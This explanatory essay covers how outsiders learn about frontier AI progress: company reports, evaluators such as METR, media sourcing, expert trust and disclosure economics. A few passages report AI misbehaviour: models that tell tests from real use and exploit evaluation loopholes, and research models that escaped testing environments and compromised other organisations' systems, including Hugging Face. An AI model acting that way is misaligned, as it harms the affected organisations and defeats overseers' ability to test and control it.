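# Sources of public information about frontier AI progress and how far to trust them

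## What people outside the companies can and cannot see

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given time. They are trained by a small number of companies, called frontier developers, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. These companies run the training, keep the records and decide most of what to publish. Everyone else learns about the models from company documents, from the outside organisations and government bodies that test them, from employees and from the press. The US government funded and helped to develop earlier emerging technologies. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the government sees much less of frontier AI, and private companies hold critical information about what the models can do.

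In November 2026, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) told American radio listeners that Anthropic's models had been improving on certain tasks about twice as fast that year as in previous years. The claim came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. METR's researchers had spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed its employees, according to an Associated Press story that KSL ran as *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Their material included scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models, and some of the scores were for models that Anthropic had not released. Without the unreleased models' scores, the claim is open to dispute. The blogger thezvi accepts METR's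 finding, but allows in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who had only the public models to go on could argue for a single jump and otherwise no change of pace.

Only METR's team and the Anthropic employees who could see the data therefore had first-hand knowledge of the claim. Anthropic also had a contractual right to redact non-public information from METR's published report. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to the notice at the start of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The radio programme, its listeners and scientists elsewhere had to take the unpublished evidence on trust.

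### From training to release

A model begins as a training run, in which computers adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, until it does well on the training material. Only the company's staff can watch the run, and outsiders cannot check even its date. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in training at the end of November 2026, which Lotz (2026) reported for the news site Axios in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post hostile to the company, says that pretraining, the long first phase of a run, would start in January instead of November. Its author also asks how anyone outside could know. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the run begin.

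There is some outside support for the claimed delay. Anthropic told investors about a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its public share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk, so even this critic believes that something was delayed. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, outside organisations whose staff work inside the developer with access to its records, systems or employees. They might be able to confirm such a date if their access covers it.

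When training ends, a company's staff get the model first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes how they use it for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic, for example, had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During that time it was an unreleased model, meaning one that exists and may be in use inside the company but is not available to the public.

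Some models stay at this stage. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that on 14 August 2026 Anthropic revealed a model more capable than its strongest product, Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff were using this "Model 2" heavily for coding and for generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. According to METR's November report, cited in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October.

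*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that unreleased models matter to outsiders because when a company's staff use their best model to do AI research, choices that no outsider can examine determine which products appear later, and when. The gap between internal and public models may also widen. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. This is a forecast from a small sample, but one participant described a plausible mechanism, in which a company trains a large model, never releases it, and uses it to teach the cheaper models that it sells.

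The public learns about this stage largely through risk reports. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its current models are. A system card is narrower and covers the developer's own tests of one model, usually at release. Anthropic explained in its February 2026 risk report that system cards assess a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, while the risk report, due every three to six months, also covers the company's security controls and safeguards. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, for example, examines how the model might cause harm by acting on its own, such as by copying itself out of the company's computers.

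Risk reports have revealed facts that reflect badly on the company. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated roughly 133 million exchanges. The numbers in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* come from Anthropic's own August report. However, there is also a longer, private version of that report, which Anthropic shared with METR for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Amodei has acknowledged that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a remark that Ball highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026).

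Developers give a few outsiders early access to their models. Third-party evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test a developer's models or review its evidence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, does similar work for the government. Government testers can bring knowledge that nobody else has. CSET mentions tests in which CAISI and the national laboratories use classified data about chemical and biological risks, and the National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear risks.

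Outsiders who are allowed to examine a model may still not get an accurate picture of it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

Once a model is released, paying users can use it, and for many products so can anyone who signs up. The company normally publishes the system card at the same time, but Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* gives two exceptions from 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about the model's safety tests, and OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1.

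Some users now measure the models' behavior themselves. Tech Trenches reports that in March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium and mentioned this only in a notice inside the product. An AI director at the chip company AMD went through 6,852 sessions and found that the median length of the model's visible reasoning had fallen from about 2,200 characters to 600. In May the outside tracker Marginlab found that Claude Opus 4.7 scored well below its usual 65% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, for five days running. The director and Marginlab did not need the company's permission to measure these drops, but they could not see the causes, since a drop may come from the model or from the settings and software around it.

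The same ambiguity affects formal tests. The software around a model during a test, called its harness, gives the model tools, memory and attempts, and can change its score. A model that fails a programming task when it has one try and can't run its code may pass if the harness lets it run the code, read the error message and try again.

### What each kind of source has to take on trust

| Kind of source | What it can observe | What it must take on trust |
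|---|---|---|
| The developer's leadership and official documents | Training, internal use, test results and incident records | That its own tests measure what staff think they measure; nearly everything about rivals |
| Individual employees | Their own team's work and the internal models they use | Other teams' results, and the overall picture that management presents |
| Third-party and embedded evaluators | The models, records and staff that the developer opens to them | That the developer has shown them everything relevant |
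| Government testers | Models that the developer provides, sometimes alongside classified knowledge of the threat | How the developer trained the model and how its staff use it |
| Independent benchmark organisations | Scores of released models, under a harness of their own choice | That the test tasks were absent from the training material; anything about unreleased models |
| Paying users | How the product behaves on their own work | Which settings the company is running, and why behaviour changes |
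| Journalists | Documents, filings, interviews and leaks | Technical results that they cannot rerun, and the candour of the people they quote |
| Outside commentators | Whatever is public, and their own use of the products | Almost everything that happens before release |

### Four questions to ask of a source

A reader can ask the same four questions about every row of the table. Does the source have access to the fact? Is the source competent to interpret it? What does the source gain by giving one answer over another? Can anyone else check the answer?

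How much outsiders can see depends on the fact in question. A customer knows whether Claude Code fixed a bug this morning, but can't tell from that whether research inside Anthropic has sped up. The Tech Trenches writer avoided the newest Claude model for most of a year and cites that experience against METR's finding, but concedes that the two can both be true, because the models may improve quickly on well-defined tests while the product gets worse at a customer's messier work. Executives overreach in a similar way when they speak for their rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI's contribution to building its own successors "is starting to happen across the industry". He has first-hand knowledge of Anthropic, but for the other companies he relies mainly on what they publish, as any reader does.

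People with good access to the facts can still misjudge them. Anthropic's employees work with its internal models every day, yet METR (2026) concluded that the company's survey of staff about their use of a model provided little evidence on the overall level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A company's tests can also stop being informative. Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident in its August assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. Reporters can also separate a finding from its qualifications. The Associated Press began its story on METR's finding by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and mentioned the restriction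 to "well specified tasks" only several paragraphs later.

Incentives are easiest to see in the companies. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that they "both do the homework and grade the homework". When METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic was two weeks from its first day of trading on the stock exchange. But the people who check and criticise the companies have incentives too. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. An evaluator that hopes for access next year has some reason to stay on good terms. In the article that quoted Wildeford, Transformer disclosed that its primary funder was Open Philanthropy, one of whose staff the article also quoted, and that the author's partner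 worked at Google DeepMind. Tech Trenches has argued for months that Anthropic's warnings coincide with its fundraising, and each new coincidence suits that argument, although the author admits to having no proof that the timing was deliberate. These incentives don't make a statement false, but they show readers where a second source would be useful.

Outsiders often have no second source to check a company's claims against. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an August 2026 editorial in *Science*, the computer-security researcher Thorsten Holz argued that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. People outside the companies have little access to results from tests of unreleased models, or from experiments on whether a model stays within its confines. As an example, Holz cited that summer's disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which each reported that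 research models had got out of their testing environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He credited the companies for reporting this, but said nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened.

An organisation may notice an intruder in its own logs, but it would not learn from them which model had acted, on what instructions, or how often the same thing had happened elsewhere. That information is in the developer's records, which are vast. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts to find its cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. METR published an independent investigation of the OpenAI incident in late August and lists it among its partnerships, so outsiders could examine the incident after it had come to light and with a company's cooperation.

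Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* contrasts this with mathematics, where an OpenAI system produced new results in the same period, along with proofs that mathematicians could check independently. Checking a proof doesn't require access to the model, but outsiders still can't tell from a correct proof how many attempts failed before it or how much the staff helped.

Outsiders can check most claims about AI progress only in part, but a careful source can at least state which parts they cannot check. For example, METR could not publish the evidence that Anthropic had redacted, but it had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

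## How particular people and organisations came to be relied on

Few people can both see inside the frontier developers and interpret what they find, which largely explains why the same names keep appearing in hearings, news stories and official reports. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in a statement quoted in a syndicated NDTV story that outside observers and policymakers find it hard to judge how quickly progress is accelerating. METR did get access to developers, but it has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), and most other evaluators are small too.

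Officials and reporters have to choose from this small group quickly. A committee may have a few weeks to find witnesses for a hearing, and a reporter may have an afternoon to find someone to quote. For *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) interviewed UK technology journalists about how they choose sources. A new source takes time to cultivate and may say nothing usable, so reporters go back to people who have already given them quick and interesting quotes. One journalist said that broadcasters in particular stay too long with anyone who has "a plausible manner and speaks well". Companies also make themselves easy to cover, and another journalist estimated getting at least one email mentioning AI every day.

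Some of the journalists admitted taking quotes from press releases or from other outlets' articles. A researcher who appears in one story is therefore likely to appear in several more, even if none of the later reporters calls. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described a similar process among scientists, which he named the Matthew effect after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more. Scientists give a famous colleague more credit than an unknown one for comparable work, which makes the famous colleague more famous. In news coverage, each appearance shows the next reporter that a person is available, speaks clearly and was acceptable to another editor, but not that the person was right.

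### Executives, scientists, evaluators and commentators

Company heads have the best access to information about frontier AI, and legislators have treated them as expert witnesses since the early days of ChatGPT. On 16 May 2023 a US Senate subcommittee heard testimony from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, along with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry. Altman proposed a new agency to license powerful models, one that might regulate OpenAI itself. Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the agency, and Altman replied that he loved his current job but could send the senators recommendations.

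By September 2026 the executives' audience included the UN Security Council, which Altman and Amodei briefed on the 23rd, according to the Associated Press. Any answers they gave there about Chinese developers or AI's effect on employment would have been the opinions of well-informed outsiders.

Eminent scientists are more independent and usually have less access. Geoffrey Hinton, who briefed the US Congress that same month, won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his early work on neural networks, the technology behind today's models. He left Google in 2023, so he can criticise the companies freely, but he has to learn about their unreleased models from others. His prize is good evidence that he understands how such systems learn, but weaker evidence that he knows how fast they improved last quarter.

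Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, has institutional backing as chair of the *International AI Safety Report*, which world leaders called for at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. According to Bengio and colleagues, more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed a draft, but the writers had full discretion over the content, and Bengio is ultimately responsible for it. The senior advisers included Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising inflated claims about AI.

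A process like this catches errors that one eminent person would miss, because people with opposing views read the same draft. It can't supply evidence that the developers have withheld, however many experts take part. The writing group also included staff of Apollo Research and of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. An official who hears similar views from Hinton, the international report and Apollo is therefore not hearing three fully independent opinions, because some of the people behind them worked together.

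Organisations that measure AI progress gained influence by publishing numbers that others could quote. In March 2025 METR published a chart of what it calls the time horizon of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. The chart became a common reference because it expresses progress in minutes and hours, which ministers and newspaper readers understand without training. Bengio and colleagues use the same kind of unit when they report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a human about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

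People then began to rely on METR for much more than the chart. In August 2026 OpenAI enlisted two METR employees and a contractor to examine how its models had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face. In September Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic, Altman endorsed the idea and President Trump supported it. According to CNBC, the evaluators took on outsized importance because there was no federal push for regulation. METR also announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Each assignment makes METR the obvious choice for the next one. But timing programming tasks, investigating a break-in and estimating why a company's research has sped up require different skills, so success at one is only moderate evidence of competence at another.

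Newsletter writers, forecasters and sceptics have little or no inside access. The blogger thezvi reads long company documents soon after they appear and summarises them at length, which is useful to officials who won't read system cards themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute collects numerical predictions from AI experts and from people with a record of accurate forecasting, and Bengio and colleagues drew on its work for their scenarios. Marcus offers dissenting views. He benefits from the Matthew effect, as the executives do, because an editor who wants balance on a deadline will look for a sceptic whose name readers already know.

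### Studies of who appears in AI news

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream UK outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles dealt with companies' products, announcements and initiatives, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk. Industry accounted for 33% of the unique sources and academia for 17%. The Reuters Institute, which published the study, misreported the 33% in its own press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, as the share of articles based on industry sources. The two measures differ because one article can quote several sources.

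A year later Brennen and colleagues counted how often 34 British and 80 American outlets had mentioned leading AI academics between 1980 and September 2019. They studied the 150 most cited AI scholars with academic email addresses in each country. The ten most mentioned scholars received 76.9% of all mentions in the UK and 70.0% in the US, although they had less than a tenth of the citations. More than half of the scholars in each country were never mentioned.

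Ties to industry predicted mentions better than anything else the researchers tested. The 29 American scholars with such ties had 19.3% of the citations and 71.9% of the mentions, while the 20 British ones had 15.0% and 56.6%. The researchers' statistical model estimated that scholars with industry ties received about 35 times as many mentions in the UK and 21 times as many in the US, but these estimates are very uncertain. Dividing the mentions by the number of scholars gives much lower ratios, about 8 and 11 respectively, so the model's estimates deserve caution. The cause is also uncertain, since companies may make scholars famous or may hire those who already are.

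More recent counts cover less ground or measure something else. Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. She also noticed that one article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert" but called people from companies simply experts. Barakat works for a firm that campaigns on the politics of technology, doesn't give the number of articles, and covers only one newspaper for three months. Comparing her 67% with the 2018 figure of 33% therefore doesn't show that industry's share has doubled.

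The newest and largest count is *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) by Carma, a company that sells media measurement. It covers 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 outlets in 37 markets. Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Musk 27%, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia 13% and Amodei 4%. A story about a lawsuit against Musk adds to his share even if the reporter never spoke to him. The data also predate the events of 2026 that put Amodei in the headlines.

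Coverage that relies heavily on industry is not always flattering. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a peer-reviewed study of three prominent US dailies, found that the tone was cautious overall but more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. On that evidence, articles that quote nobody outside the company warrant the most caution.

### Why readers cannot avoid depending on experts

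A reader who learns all this might decide that no source of knowledge deserves trust, a view the Reuters Institute (2026) calls epistemic nihilism. A more moderate reader might decide to ignore the experts and examine the evidence personally. Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this would leave the reader with worse beliefs.

Hardwig imagines an expert, A, who has evidence for some claim, and a layperson, B, who has none. B has not done the research, could not do it competently, can't assess A's research and may not even understand it. But B may have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for the claim, for example because B knows that A has studied the question systematically for years. Hardwig holds that B's belief is then rational, because otherwise most of what anyone believes in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as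 their society learned more. A person can avoid relying on one expert, or on a few, but someone who tried to do without all experts would end up with crude and untested opinions.

B can check A by asking another expert, C. Hardwig points out that this only lengthens the chain, since B now depends on C as well. The chain also has to end with someone who has the evidence. For METR's finding about Anthropic, it runs from a radio listener through Marketplace to people at METR who saw evidence. Many confident statements about unreleased models fail this test because commentators are repeating other commentators, and the first one was guessing.

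Hardwig's argument is less helpful when experts disagree. He mentions a patient whose doctors disagree and insists that the patient should not make the diagnosis alone, but he does not say how to choose between the doctors.

### Five ways to choose between experts

Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to decide which experts to trust: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. The dispute over whether AI progress is accelerating is a hard test for all five. METR's finding about Anthropic is on one side, and critics such as the Tech Trenches blogger, who see no matching improvement in the products, are on the other.

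**Arguments.** Goldman distinguishes exoteric statements, which a novice can check, from esoteric ones, which only an expert can. METR's argument depends heavily on esoteric statements. It was confident that growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, but a novice can't test that, and the redactions prevent most experts from testing it either. A novice can still watch how each side handles objections. Goldman treats an expert who answers the opponent's points, and whose own points go unanswered, as probably the better informed. METR raised two objections to its own finding. The acceleration might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, and Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger. The Tech Trenches writer concedes that models may be improving on well-specified tasks, so a careful novice can conclude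 that the two sides are partly talking about different things, but can't tell how large the acceleration was. Goldman also warns against taking quick, smooth answers as a sign of knowledge, since debaters and witnesses can learn to give them through coaching, and chief executives get a lot of practice at it.

**Agreement.** It seems obvious that ten experts are better than one, but Goldman uses probability theory to show that this depends on how the ten reached their opinions. Suppose that expert X believes a hypothesis H. The weight of X's opinion is a ratio:

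P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)

When a second expert, Y, agrees with X, the novice should multiply that ratio by another:

P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)

If Y merely repeats X, Y is as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right. The second ratio is then 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. This holds even if Y repeats X only some of the time.

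Suppose a reader starts with even odds that AI progress is accelerating, and thinks METR is three times as likely to report acceleration if it is real than if it isn't. If METR reports it, the reader's confidence should rise to 75%. It should stay at 75% if twenty newspapers then print the finding. But suppose a second evaluator runs its own tests, and would agree with METR 80% of the time when METR is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. If the second evaluator agrees, the odds rise from 3 to 1 to 12 to 1, or about 92%. These figures are invented, but they show why one independent check should raise confidence more than any number of repetitions.

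In the real dispute, KSL, NDTV and Marketplace all repeated METR's finding, so the three together count once. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement adds some evidence, because he could have noticed an error that METR missed. But METR worked from Anthropic's data, and a flaw in that data would have misled both. By this criterion, all these sources together count as one and a half.

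**Appraisals and credentials.** A novice can also look to recognised experts, but the most decorated ones disagree. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the same line of research, so their credentials don't show whose view to trust. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI may surpass humans before anyone knows how to control it, while LeCun has argued for years that language models are a dead end. The most prominent recommendation of METR came from Amodei, who named it in his September essay as an appropriate evaluator. He knows its work well, but METR examines his own company. An appraisal from a rival evaluator or an academic statistician would count for more.

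Goldman's rule is that a novice should favour an expert with no bias over one with a clear bias. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The rule doesn't settle the acceleration dispute, because everyone in it has something to gain. Fast progress attracts investors to Anthropic's share sale, and sceptics have audiences who expect scepticism. Goldman also describes a bias that can affect a whole research community, when its members exaggerate their findings to outsiders to win funding. Evaluators of AI risk could be suspected of this, because they receive more donations and invitations when people are worried.

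Knowing a speaker's interest also doesn't tell the novice which way a statement leans. METR compared Anthropic's August risk report with non-public data and concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration". A company about to sell shares might have been expected to overstate it. Interests are more informative when a particular statement goes against them. METR's criticism is more believable because METR could have lost future access by making it.

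These four criteria settle little, so a reader may sympathise with *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman that argues for giving up the search for a solution. Goldman's answer to such pessimism is the fifth criterion, which he thought might be the novice's best.

### Track records

Goldman argues that a statement only experts can assess today may become one that everybody can assess later, so a novice can verify that someone has expertise without acquiring it. For example, only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but on the day anyone in the right town can see whether the prediction was right.

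The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys make this possible for AI, because they attach numbers and dates to expert opinion. The median expert in its panel forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of difficult competitive programming problems. The actual score was 33%, more than double the forecast. The institute cautions that the benchmark's organisers add new problems over time, so the forecast and the score may refer to different problem sets, which can vary in difficulty.

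Even without the caveat, this is only one question, and the median doesn't show how individual experts did. Half of the panel gave 14% or more, and some of them may have been close. The miss is a reason to suspect that the typical expert expects too little from AI on programming tests. It isn't evidence of acceleration, since experts can also underestimate a steady trend. To test for acceleration, forecasters would have to predict scores at several dates, so that others could compare the predicted change of pace with the actual one.

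People who expect fast progress have also made wrong predictions. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, human programmers across the industry were still writing far more than 10% of it. Because he had given a number and a date, anyone could see that he was wrong on timing. Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared in March 2022, a year before OpenAI released GPT-4. His critics count it as a failed forecast, and he replies that the unreliability he described has persisted. The title specified no score or deadline, so a novice can't judge who is right.

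Marcus has since made his predictions easier to check. At the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a public bet on how many of ten tasks AI would manage by the end of 2027. Some of the tasks, such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, will need judges, but anyone who has seen a new film can check whether AI has followed its plot.

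## Why companies disclose some things and withhold others

A frontier developer can mislead the public without publishing anything false. It might report the three tests on which its new model did well and leave out the two on which it did badly. Selective disclosure means publishing some true information and withholding other information, so that readers get a different impression than the full record would give them. Economists have studied it since the early 1980s, mostly with listed companies and their share prices in mind, and their models help work out what a company's silence probably means.

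### Why silence should count as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic argument in 1981. It concerns facts that a company can withhold but can't lie about, because somebody can verify them. Suppose many companies each test a model's reliability and get a score between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each company wants outsiders to think as highly of its model as possible. If a company publishes its score, outsiders believe it. If it stays silent, they assume its score is the average among all the silent companies.

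Suppose companies' results are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and at first only those with results above 0.9 publish. The average among the rest is 0.45, so outsiders assume that a silent company's result is about 0.45, and every company above that would do better to publish. Once they have, the average among silent companies drops to 0.225, which gives companies between 0.225 and 0.45 a reason to publish. This continues until only a company with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by publishing. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls this the "unraveling" argument.

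In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith explains the argument to Stanford students using their own grades, then proves it. In the proof, a company with result T is equally happy to publish or stay silent. Companies with results below T stay silent and are judged by their average, which is T/2 if results are evenly spread. The company at T is equally happy with either choice only if T = T/2, so T must be 0.

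If a developer reported a benchmark for three models in a row but not for the fourth, readers have some reason to suspect a poor score, though the developer may have dropped the test because it had become too easy. This inference also depends on four assumptions: publishing costs nothing, outsiders know that the company has the result, they can verify it, and the company wants only to make its model look more capable. Often, none of these holds for frontier developers.

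### When outsiders don't know whether a result exists

Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) is about why managers withhold information that would move the share price but not harm future earnings if disclosed. As Smith explains the model, a manager who has no information can't prove that, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and hope investors assume there is no news.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that a company has a result and a 20% chance that it has none. Two groups are now silent. Companies without a result make up 0.2 of the total, and their models are average, at 0.5. Companies hiding a result below T make up 0.8 × T of the total, and their average is T/2. The average for all silent companies is therefore:

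(0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8T × T/2) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8T)

A company exactly at the threshold gets the same estimate whether it publishes or not, so this average must equal T. Multiplying out gives:

0.2T + 0.8T² = 0.1 + 0.4T²

0.4T² + 0.2T − 0.1 = 0

T ≈ 0.31

Companies with results below about 0.31 stay silent, as do companies with no results. Together they make up about 45% of all companies. Slightly more than half of the silent companies are withholding results, so an outsider who assumed the worst about all of them would be unfair to those with nothing to disclose.

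If outsiders were 95% sure that each company had a result, the threshold in the same calculation would fall to about 0.18. Bad results are therefore harder to hide when outsiders know that a test took place. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that companies state before a training run which internal teams and outside bodies will test the model, and how long the testers will have. After release, outsiders could compare the published results with that list and ask about any that are missing.

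### When publishing has a cost

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model restores the assumption that everyone knows the company has a result, but makes publishing expensive. The company may have to pay someone to verify the result, or the result may help its rivals. Suppose the cost is 0.1 on the same scale. A company at the threshold is left with T − 0.1 if it publishes and gets the silent average, T/2, if it doesn't:

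T − 0.1 = T/2

T = 0.2

Companies withhold results below 0.2, and outsiders value every silent company at 0.1. A company with a result of 0.15 is better than outsiders think, but it stays silent because publishing would leave it with only 0.05 after the cost of 0.1. Because results are evenly spread in this example, doubling the cost doubles the threshold for publishing, and no company publishes anything if the cost is 0.5 or more.

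The cost can also change with time. Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, notes that if it falls, so does the threshold, which may explain why some companies report late. A training method that rivals want to copy in January may be common knowledge by summer, and its inventor then loses little by describing it. In a model of facts that change over time, *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) finds that holders of recent observations pay to prove how recent those observations are, while holders of old ones don't and can't be told apart. A reader therefore has some reason to think an undated benchmark score is old.

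In practice, outsiders rarely know a company's disclosure cost. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) model a cost that varies between companies and is known only to the company itself. Verrecchia's model is the special case in which every company has the same cost. Dye's is the special case in which the cost is zero for companies that have a result and infinite for those that have none to publish.

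Suppose half the companies can publish at no cost and the other half would lose 0.2, which keeps the average cost at 0.1. Outsiders would then estimate a silent company's result at about 0.14. Companies with no cost would publish any result above 0.14, while the others would publish only above 0.34. A company with no cost would therefore publish a result of 0.18, which every company would have hidden when the cost was 0.1 for all, and a company with the higher cost would hide a respectable 0.3. When Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts, they found many more negative surprises than the classic models allow, and estimated that disclosure costs were high on average and varied widely. Those data come from ordinary listed companies, but they are a reason not to treat every silence as equally suspicious.

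### Claims that nobody can check

Many statements about AI progress can't be verified. An executive who calls an unreleased model "a big step forward" is engaging in what economists call cheap talk, a claim that the speaker gives up nothing by making and the listener can't check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker's interests differ from the listener's.

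*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), notes for an MIT game theory course, gives a numerical example. The truth lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants to estimate it correctly, while the speaker wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high. If the listener believed exact numbers, the speaker would overstate the truth by 0.1, so the listener can't trust exact numbers. But the speaker can credibly say whether the truth is "low" or "high".

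To find the dividing line, t, consider a speaker for whom the truth is exactly t. The listener estimates t/2 after hearing "low" and (1 + t)/2 after hearing "high". The speaker's preferred estimate, t + 0.1, must be halfway between them, or the speaker would favour one message:

t + 0.1 = (2t + 1)/4

t = 0.3

With a single message, the speaker can convey at most whether the truth is below or above 0.3. Wolitzky shows that the speaker and listener can do better over several rounds in which chance determines whether the speaker gets to say more. As the speaker's bias grows, the dividing line for a single message falls, until at a bias of 0.25 it reaches zero and the message carries no information. Cheap talk also carries no information if the speaker wants the highest possible estimate whatever the truth, as an executive whose only aim is to raise money would.

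Comparisons can be more credible than praise. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who doesn't care which one the buyer takes. The buyer can't rely on the seller's claim that both are excellent, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. By the same reasoning, a developer's statement that its model is better at programming than at legal work is more credible than a claim that it is superb at both, provided the developer doesn't earn more from programmers.

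Companies' statements often fall between verifiable facts and cheap talk, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats as the ends of a continuum. The penalty for a false statement depends on where the company makes it. Anthropic risked legal trouble if it misdescribed its training delay in its prospectus, but would have risked less by exaggerating in a podcast interview.

### Investors and regulators as two audiences

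Frontier developers speak to people who react in opposite ways to the same news. An investor may pay more for shares in a company with a very capable model, while a regulator may decide that the model needs restrictions.

Suppose a model's true capability is 0.6, and the company would like investors to believe it is 0.7 and regulators to believe it is 0.5. If the company can speak to each group privately, it has a reason to overstate the capability to investors and understate it to regulators. If both groups hear the same statement, exaggeration pleases investors but alarms regulators. When the two groups matter equally to the company, and its loss grows with the square of each group's distance from the estimate it wants that group to hold, its preferred public estimate is 0.6, the true value. If investors matter twice as much, it is about 0.63. Wolitzky makes the general point that public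 communication can be more credible than private communication when the speaker's biases towards two listeners are opposed. He adds that speaking publicly can also prevent communication that would have worked in private, if one listener shares the speaker's aims and the other's aims are very different.

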